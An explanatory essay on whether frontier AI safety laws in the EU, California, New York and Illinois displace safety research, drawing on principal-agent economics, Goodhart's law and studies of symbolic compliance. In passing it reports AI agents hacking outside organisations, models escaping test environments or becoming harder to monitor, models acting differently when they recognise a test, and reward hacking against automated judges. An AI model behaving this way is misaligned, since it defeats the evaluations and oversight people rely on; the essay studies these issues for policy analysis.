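# Does AI safety regulation displace safety research? Compliance work, regulated metrics and the evidence

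## The claim, and what AI safety rules require

AI safety regulation requires developers of the most capable AI models to look for serious dangers in those models, reduce the dangers they find, and report on both efforts to the public or a regulator. The European Union and California have such rules in force, and New York and Illinois have passed rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. Some researchers fear that these rules will move the few people able to work on unsolved safety problems onto standard tests and paperwork. Others expect the rules to bring money, staff and rigour to a science of testing that companies would otherwise neglect.

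An invented case illustrates the worry. A company's six-person safety team has spent a year trying to work out how to tell whether a model behaves well because of its goals or only because it has recognised a test, a problem with no known solution. The company wants to release a new model in eight weeks, and the law requires it to report before then on whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer networks or slip out of human control. The company can be fined if it misses the deadline for the report. The research has no deadline or penalty, and eight weeks of work on it may well produce nothing to show an inspector. The team leader therefore moves four of the six people from the research to the report.

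Those four are doing compliance work, which is effort spent meeting a rule and proving that the company has met it, through required tests, documents, reports and audits. Substantive safety research is work on problems nobody yet knows how to solve. The two overlap, because the four might invent a better test for escape from human control while they write. Crowding out means that a rule leads to less substantive safety research than there would have been without it, and crowding in means that it leads to more. Either effect is hard to study because nobody can observe the same company in the same year without the law.

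### Five premises

The claim that safety rules displace safety research rests on five premises, and evidence can bear on each separately.

1. The same people do both kinds of work. If lawyers and a hired testing firm produce the report, the six researchers lose only the hours they spend answering questions.
2. Rules reward what an outsider can audit. A regulator can check that a document exists or that a test ran before release. It is much harder to check that a team thought well about a problem and got nowhere. A regulated metric is a number, test result or document that a rule accepts as evidence of safety.
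3. What an outsider can audit differs from what matters. Were the required test a good measure of danger, moving staff onto it would cost little. The gap may also widen with use: Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure.
4. The company would otherwise have done the displaced research. Without the law, managers might have moved the six to product work, or never have hired them.
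5. New resources do not make up the loss. A rule can lead the company to hire, and can create customers for outside testing firms and university groups, so the count has to cover the whole field as well as the one team.

All five premises must be at least partly true together for the claim to hold. Most are matters of degree. For example, if the company would have done half of the displaced research anyway, the claimed effect is half as large. The premises are also related. A shortage of trained people would support both the premise about shared staff and the one about new resources, because companies could not quickly hire more experts even with more money.

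### Two other complaints about regulation

Critics of AI rules often conflate the claim that regulation displaces safety research with the complaint that compliance costs protect large firms because small ones cannot afford them. But a rule could favour large firms without affecting their research. The American state laws described below put their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This weakens the complaint about competition but not the worry about research, because these developers may have larger safety teams to divert to compliance work.

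The other complaint, that rules slow AI down, is separate from the claim that they displace safety research. The Trump administration shares the concern about speed. An executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, finds the same concern in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opens by calling for the removal of red tape. A law that delayed a release by two months would give the six researchers two more months with the model before the public had it, while a different law could leave the release date alone and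 take up all the team's spare time. Figures on delay or total compliance cost are therefore weak evidence of crowding out unless they also show whose time the company spent.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Common forms include benchmarks, which use a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules to compare models, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. In a human uplift study, researchers measure how much better people perform a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, with the model's help than without it.

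An audit is an independent examination of whether a company has done what a rule, or its own published policy, requires. The law firm Cooley (2026), writing on the Illinois act, describes the move towards audits as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. An auditor who checks processes can truthfully report that a company ran every evaluation it had promised, even if those evaluations measured little of importance.

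### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that may pose "systemic" risk (a risk of large-scale harm). The current test is whether training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation nonprofit METR, says that the European AI Office, the Commission body in charge of enforcement, can grant a waiver.

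The Article requires providers of such models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the Act is vague about what this means in practice. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must demonstrate compliance by other means.

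In CSET's account of the procedure, before a release or a major update the company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur, gathers evidence, and runs state-of-the-art evaluations, which may include benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies. It uses these to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, then compares the estimate with risk tiers it set in advance. If any risk is above the acceptable tier, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process before it releases the model.

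The company writes a framework, which describes its general method and defines acceptable risk, and a model report, which justifies the judgement that a particular model's risks are acceptable. The public sees little of either, because the Code requires published summaries only when a model might be riskier than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as is needed to manage the risk.

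The Code also requires work from people who are in short supply. Kodama and Chen list what evaluators should have where the assessment calls for it: access to a model's internal activity and to versions with few safeguards, a recommended minimum of twenty business days before release, and enough computing power, staff and engineering help. Companies must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's definition.

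It is unclear whether this work counts as research. No settled method exists for showing that a capable model will stay under control, so a team that takes the evaluation duty seriously may end up doing research. But each company sets its own acceptable level of risk, as CSET notes, and could define that level in terms of what its existing tests already measure. How much research the Code displaces or prompts depends heavily on where companies set those levels and whether the AI Office objects.

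The Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives their postponed starting dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which the law defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. These risks are weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes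 that a model commits on its own, and models evading control. Large developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

SB 53 prescribes no particular test. The company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents this as a deliberate response to lawmakers not yet knowing which practices work. Under the approach it describes, companies design the practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. SB 53 leaves a company free to put its researchers on the problems it thinks most serious, but a company that fears the fine also has some reason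 to promise only what it can easily prove it has done.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad compliance obligations without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted the $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. CSIS adds that a requirement to use third-party evaluators was dropped after fierce opposition. On Kodama and Chen's reading, the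 act is still stricter than California's law about how quickly developers must report incidents and how much detail their frameworks must contain. Davis Polk explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement with the Attorney General.

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 and made it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects for the framework, including the risk that a model used inside the company will evade human oversight. Before deploying a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. A developer that already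 includes this information in a system card, the technical document many companies release with a model, meets this requirement, so some of its compliance work is work it was already doing.

The audit is the larger addition. Every year the developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, and may not tie the fee to the outcome. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, on any material deviations and on its internal controls. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The act requires the auditor to have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so auditors will recruit from the same small pool as research teams. The auditor must judge whether the company complied with its framework and disclosure duties, but need not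 judge whether the model is safe.

The table lists the remaining terms. They come from the Illinois statute, Kodama and Chen, and Morrison Foerster, except the European fines, which come from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
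| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. That share falls as the company grows, whereas the maximum European fine rises. If fear of penalties moves researchers onto compliance work, the effect should appear first in work for the EU. No company faces these penalties merely for neglecting an open research problem.

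### The first European requests

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only talk to companies about Article 55. It can now demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The European Commission still says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, found them less simple than the title suggests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on their Article 55 duties. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had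 asked how companies prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that does not answer can expect a second request, and then a fine.

Security engineers can answer most of the question about theft, and lawyers can handle copyright, so safety researchers do only part of the work that requests like these require. Later questions were closer to the researchers' subject. In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act even covers a model that escapes from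 a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Monitoring them is an unsolved technical problem, and a serious answer would need the people who work on it. The question is more likely to lead to research, rather than only a well-written reply, if the AI Office can test what it receives. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in the newsletter, warns that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations. It urges the EU to build the capacity to check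 them, including claims about computing power and evaluation results.

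## Economic theory of measured and unmeasured effort

Economists have a standard model of what happens when someone rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure. The model, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does the work and divides limited attention among several tasks. The paper opens with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by scores would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

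Paying teachers for test scores makes them work more, but it also draws their attention away from whatever the tests miss. The best reward for a measurable task therefore depends on how hard the agent's other tasks are to measure. In an extreme case described by Holmstrom and Milgrom, a homeowner can see whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure how carefully the builder works, and a job done without care is worth nothing. If the builder can move attention freely between speed and care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the builder's attention to speed. This result also assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus.

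In the AI case, the regulator is the principal and the frontier developer is the agent. Compliance work that outsiders can audit corresponds to the test scores, and substantive safety research corresponds to creative thinking. The assumption about willing work matters here too, because none of the laws described above pays a company to study unsolved problems. A company that does such research does it for its own reasons, such as the convictions of its staff or fear of an accident.

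### A worked example

Suppose a lab chooses an amount a of auditable work and an amount r of research. Each unit of auditable work brings the lab a return w, which includes the fines it avoids, and each unit of research brings a return v. The two together cost the lab

a²/2 + r²/2 + k·a·r.

The squared terms mean that each further unit of a task is harder to do than the one before. If k is positive, doing more of one task makes the other harder, as when both need the same six people. If k is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier, as when a test built for the regulator produces data that the researchers needed anyway.

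The lab does best where one more unit of each task costs exactly what it brings in, which gives w = a + k·r and v = r + k·a. Solving the pair gives

r = (v − k·w)/(1 − k²) and a = (w − k·v)/(1 − k²),

as long as k lies between −1 and 1 and both amounts come out positive. Now set v at 1 and let a new rule raise w from 0.6 to 1.2. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real lab.

| How the tasks interact | Research before and after the rule | Auditable work before and after the rule |
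|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0.93 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.93 |
| They are independent (k = 0) | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 1.20 |
| They help each other (k = −0.25) | 1.23 → 1.39 | 0.91 → 1.55 |

The same rule cuts research by 43%, leaves it alone or raises it by 13%, depending only on k.

Rearranging the condition for research gives r = v − k·a, so each extra unit of auditable work reduces research by k units. The same is true if the law orders a minimum amount of auditable work. In the competing case, the rule adds 0.8 units of auditable work and removes 0.4 units of research. If a unit of auditable work does 0.7 times as much for safety as a unit of research, total safety rises by 0.16. If it does only 0.3 times as much, total safety falls by 0.16. The break-even value is k, here 0.5, so total safety falls only if a unit of auditable work does less for safety than k units of research.

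So a fall in research does not by itself show that a rule did harm. Where k is zero or negative, the rule can reduce safety only if the auditable work is itself harmful, for instance because a reassuring report leads people to trust a dangerous AI model. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the same test by working out the principal's best reward for a measurable task. Their formula subtracts the value of the unmeasured work that the reward displaces. If the result is negative, the principal should discourage the measurable task even though it has some value.

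A rule can also change v. If the regulator starts asking hard questions about an unsolved problem, good answers become more valuable to the lab. In the competing case, a rise in v from 1 to 1.3 would bring research back to 0.93 despite the higher return on auditable work. Regulatory pressure can therefore crowd in research even when both tasks need the same people.

When k is large, small differences between rules can have large effects. At k = 0.9, the lab does only research whether w is 0.6 or 0.8, but abandons research entirely if w is 1.2. Evidence that a mild rule did no damage would then be a poor guide to the effects of a stricter one.

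Managers have some control over k. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks that are hardest to monitor to one worker and the easiest to another, so that strong rewards for the measurable tasks cannot draw attention from the rest. A lab that followed this advice would put compliance in its own department. But researchers who never run the required tests learn nothing from them, so the split would lose any benefit from a negative k. The finding also depends on managers being free to divide tasks and having a second worker available. That may not be possible in AI safety, where evaluating whether a model could escape human control may need the same expert who studies the problem.

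### Four ways a measure can fail

The worked example treats the safety value of auditable work as constant, but Goodhart's law suggests that this value will fall as companies put more effort into the measure. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated an early version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms and illustrates them with wind speeds, school tests and cobras. The AI examples below are invented and all use the same evaluation. A regulator sends an AI model 1,000 dangerous requests, and the company may release the model if it refuses at least 95% of them.

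Regressional Goodhart comes from chance. If a company trains twenty versions of its model and submits the one that refuses most often, part of that version's lead is luck, because the test requests happened to suit it. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the spread of scores, a version that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points better. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random. This effect occurs with every imperfect measure, but a regulator who knows how noisy the test is can discount the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat.

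Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes a score outside the range in which anyone has checked what it means. Suppose that among models refusing 60% to 90% of the requests, those that refused more were safer. A company then reaches 99.9% by training its model to refuse anything that mentions a pathogen. Hospital laboratories find the model useless and switch to one with weaker safeguards. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why the original relationship can fail at the extremes: it was too simple to describe the data fully, or different processes operate there. Because the change can be sudden, it is harder to foresee than the effect of chance.

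Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score without changing what used to produce it. Careful training might make a model both refuse more test requests and behave more safely in use. If the regulator gives every company sample refusals to train on, scores rise even at careless companies, though the rest of their training is no more careful than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against an automated judge of their answers, describes a similar possibility. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the judge may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

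Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. The company wants to release its model, so it collects requests resembling the regulator's and trains the model to refuse them. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a documented case in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

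Companies under continuous monitoring can also use other tactics, such as delaying a report or choosing a favourable definition. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates several of these tactics but does not estimate how often real companies use them. The AI model itself could also be the second party. The 2022 study of automated judges describes its models as too weak to manipulate the judge, and says its scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

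The right remedy depends on what causes the problem. Keeping the 1,000 requests secret would make it harder for the company to train on them, but it would not stop a model from refusing every question about pathogens.

How far the value of a measure falls also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. In the worked example, when the tasks compete, further auditable work reduces safety even under the weak form, because it displaces research and adds no safety itself. When the tasks are independent, it reduces safety only under the strong form.

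The gap between what tests cover and what matters may also widen as AI systems do more. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents, with the agent's designer as the principal. They prove that an agent with a fixed budget of effort, trained on a score that covers only some aspects of quality, gives the other aspects no more effort than the designer would want, and usually less. In their count, each tool an agent can use adds one aspect to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools give 55 aspects to check and twenty give 210.

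Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of interactions, the share of interactions that tests cover shrinks towards zero. A regulator's fixed list of required tests would have the same problem. However, this assumes that each interaction needs a separate test, and a well-chosen test might cover many at once.

### When a published metric can still limit harm

Better design can prevent some of these failures. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies when an audit metric can guarantee less harm even though the company knows the metric in advance. The paper is about recommender systems, the software that decides what users see on an online platform. British and EU online-safety rules cover these systems.

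A platform can show the same harmful post under different captions, thumbnails or wordings. Audit software scores each version from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the average score of the posts it shows is at or below a published limit. In a constructed example, the original version of a harmful post scores 0.85 and a disguised version scores 0.10, though both do the same harm. If the limit is 0.10, a platform that shows only the disguised version passes.

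The proposed repair groups versions that mean the same thing and gives every version the highest score in its group, so the platform gains nothing by disguising harmful items. Burnat and Davidson prove that the harmful share of what users see then cannot exceed the average score divided by α (the lowest group score among the harmful items), plus an allowance for labelling errors. With α at 0.85, a limit of 0.20 on the average score and no labelling errors, at most 23.5% of what users see can be harmful, whatever the platform is trying to maximise.

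In the example, a platform maximizing engagement showed only harmful items under the original metric and 7.4% harmful items under the repaired one. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the average share of harmful items fell from 100% to 11.6%. Engagement also fell, so the platform could no longer pass the audit without giving some up.

The guarantee holds only if the auditor groups the versions correctly and recognises at least one version of every harmful item. If the software scores every version of some harmful item below 0.05, the formula's upper limit on the harmful share exceeds 400%, so it guarantees nothing. The proof does not cover platforms that invent disguises outside the published list or lobby over its contents, and all the scores are synthetic.

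An equivalent audit of a frontier AI model would group every rewording of a dangerous request and score the model by its worst answer. The guarantee does not carry over, because nobody can list every rewording and a model may behave differently in use than in a test. Scoring by the worst answer found would still remove the reward for handling only the obvious wording. In the worked example's terms, it would raise the value of each unit of auditable work, and it could also take up more of the researchers' time.

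### When regulation raises or lowers investment

A rule could also change how much companies spend on safety overall. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a general AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, the firms negotiate their fees, and each firm then adds its own safety training before selling its product. Accidents cost the firms money, and more safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

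In this model, a minimum safety standard never lowers total investment. A standard for the firms' products has no effect if the market would have met it anyway. If the law makes the provider invest more, the firms cut back, but by no more than the provider adds. However, a very strict standard may reduce profits enough that firms stop using AI or the provider leaves the market.

Liability can raise or lower investment in safety. Making the provider pay for accidents gives it and the firms more reason to prevent them, but it also makes each sale less profitable, which reduces what they gain from investing. Investment falls when most of the new cost comes from accidents that safety data cannot prevent. If the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and investment stays the same.

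*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reached a less reassuring result with one provider and one specialist firm that adapts the provider's model. An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each side earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays half the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 and the provider's profit is 1.5.

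Now a law requires the specialist's product to have at least 1.6 units. The provider can choose to add nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference, and the provider's profit rises to 1.6. The product ends up less safe than it was without the law. A second minimum, on the provider, can prevent this, and Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen minimums on both can improve safety and leave both better off. Tsoy does not find that regulation backfires, and attributes Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simplified costs and to its not representing competition and bargaining directly. The European and American duties on frontier developers fall on the provider, so they do not create the case in which safety fell.

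Neither model can show research being displaced. Laufer and colleagues represent safety as a single number, so one kind of safety work cannot replace another in their model. Tsoy extends the analysis to several safety properties but lets companies choose their spending on each separately, which amounts to setting k to zero. That paper also assumes perfect enforcement, has the regulator pay the administrative cost of audits, and excludes catastrophic risks, the main concern of frontier AI rules. Its safety investment consists of more data for existing training methods. The results therefore support the view that rules can raise safety spending, but they don't show how much of that spending would go to unsolved problems.

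### The size of k and the safety budget

Theory does not determine the sign or size of k, which probably differs between duties within the same law. It may be near zero for a framework that lawyers can write. For a test of loss of control, it may be positive or negative, because the test takes up researchers' time but may also give them useful tools and results. k could also start high, while only the existing staff know how to do the work, and fall as the company trains others.

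The safety budget may matter even more. In the worked example the lab was free to expand, and in the competing case its total effort grew from 1.07 to 1.47 units. If managers instead freeze total effort at its old level, each added unit of auditable work takes a full unit from research, whatever the value of k. With the same rise in w, research falls from 0.93 to 0.33 when the tasks compete, from 1.00 to 0.70 when they are independent, and from 1.23 to 0.99 even when they help each other. Total safety then rises only if a unit of auditable work is worth more than a unit of research, or if it makes the remaining research sufficiently more productive, for example by supplying useful test data.

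Wang and Huang assume a fixed budget, whereas Tsoy lets investment grow whenever that is worthwhile. This difference largely explains why only Wang and Huang predict that unmeasured work will be neglected. For an AI lab, a fixed budget is most plausible in the weeks before a release, when there is no time to hire and train new specialists. Over several years the lab can recruit, so studies of research spending in other regulated industries are more informative about that longer period than about the eight weeks before a deadline.

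## Field studies of compliance that changes little

The economic models assume that a company under a rule does the auditable work. Social scientists who interview employees, watch them at work and collect internal documents have often found symbolic compliance instead, in which a company keeps the forms that a rule requires but leaves the underlying practice unchanged.

Symbolic compliance differs from crowding out and may even prevent it, because a framework that two lawyers can write takes little of safety researchers' time. Research may still suffer, because a regulator who accepts the framework as proof of safety will not ask how the company knows its model is safe, and the company then has less to gain from finding out.

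### From a vague duty to accepted proof

The fullest evidence comes from American employment law. Civil rights statutes forbid discrimination without telling employers which policies or offices to set up. Employers responded with visible measures, such as grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), the sociologist Lauren Edelman traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. Formal procedures spread, and managers and lawyers came to treat having them as compliance. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's later book, describes these practices as appearing to prohibit discrimination but doing little to change it.

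Courts increasingly accepted the procedures as proof of fair treatment. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, where a judge inferred fair treatment from a policy or office without seriously examining whether it worked. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) report that judges deferred in no federal appeals court opinions before 1980 but in almost 30% by the mid-1990s. In one trial court case they describe, a worker alleged that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's procedure required her to complain first to that supervisor and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that any reasonable policy was enough.

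A worker's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower for each structure that a judge deferred to. The drop was almost as large as when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate. Written opinions can't rule out that some judges decided for the employer first and cited the structure afterwards. But Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared opinions by the same judge, and in a type of ruling where the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour.

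Judges were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives. A regulator deciding whether an AI model has acceptable goals is in much the same position, and may be just as tempted to look at the company's procedures instead.

Two books describe a similar pattern outside employment. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued that auditors who cannot judge the quality of an organisation's work check its internal controls instead, and that organisations then arrange themselves to be easy to audit. He drew largely on British experience and did not study a sample of firms. For *Industry Unbound*, Ari Waldman, a law professor, interviewed scores of technology workers and read internal documents. He described privacy offices that produced assessments and records while engineers designed products with little regard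 for them.

Some formal structures are more than symbolic. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of their diversity programmes. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did least to raise the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Making a person or committee responsible for progress, or writing a plan with goals, produced the broadest increases and made the other programmes work better. Employers chose which measures to adopt, though, and those that appointed a diversity manager may already have been more serious about change.

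Some programmes also worked better at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules, which typically put a manager in charge of compliance. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) summarises early studies that found government reviews of affirmative action raised the number and rank of Black employees. This suggests that, at an AI company, a rule giving a named officer the authority to stop a release would change more than a rule requiring safety training for all staff.

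### Privacy offices and nursing homes where practice changed

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan also studied corporate privacy offices, interviewing the officers who ran them, and were more hopeful than Waldman. They found that privacy practices went deeper where the rules were less detailed and the enforcers were active. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission brought cases under a broad ban on unfair and deceptive conduct, and companies could not be sure what it would object to next. Following a checklist offered little protection, so privacy officers gained a say in product design.

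The duties in this case were as vague as those in employment law, but practice still changed, possibly because the commission kept asking new questions, while judges had accepted employers' procedures without testing them. If so, the vagueness of Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters less than how hard the AI Office presses companies on their answers.

The choice of interviewees may also explain part of the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to privacy officers known as leaders in their field, who have reason to describe their offices as influential. Waldman also spoke to people in less senior roles, who may not know about products that a privacy officer stopped early. Both accounts could be accurate, either about different companies or about different levels of the same company.

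John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing home inspection in the United States, England and Australia in *Regulating Aged Care*. They use the word ritualism for following procedures while losing sight of their purpose, and found a lot of it where inspectors worked through long lists of detailed rules. Homes learned to produce the records that inspectors wanted. Inspection worked better for a time under an Australian design in which inspectors judged homes against a short list of broad outcomes and talked with residents and staff about whether the home achieved them.

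That design depended on residents being able to say how staff treated them. An inspector of AI models has no equally trustworthy source of evidence, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Employees are the nearest substitute, and the inspector would need to speak to them without their managers present.

These studies cannot establish how common symbolic compliance is, because researchers study only the companies that let them in and the people who agree to talk. Interviews provide even weaker evidence about research that a company gave up. A team leader can describe a project that stalled while the team wrote a report, but can only guess whether managers would have funded the project without the rule.

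### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, offers a test of the pattern in AI. Vilda Vera Mayuga (2025), commissioner of the city department that enforces the law, told a City Council committee that employers may not use certain automated tools for employment decisions unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

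The regulated metric is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score candidates, the ratio uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with the city law, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

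In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices to candidates from 391 employers, searching as a job seeker might and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. Only 267 of the 391 were advertising jobs in New York at the time, and those 267 had published 14 of the audits.

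The 373 missing audits do not prove that any employer broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets this test, so two companies can use the same software and only one need an audit. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a company is breaking the law or has no duty under it.

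Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) gave another reason why companies don't post their audits. Publishing a bad ratio can invite a discrimination suit that costs more than the city's fine, so a lawyer may advise breaking the disclosure rule. Some of these auditors had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The study also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. The researchers sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, and not every auditor with published work agreed to take part.

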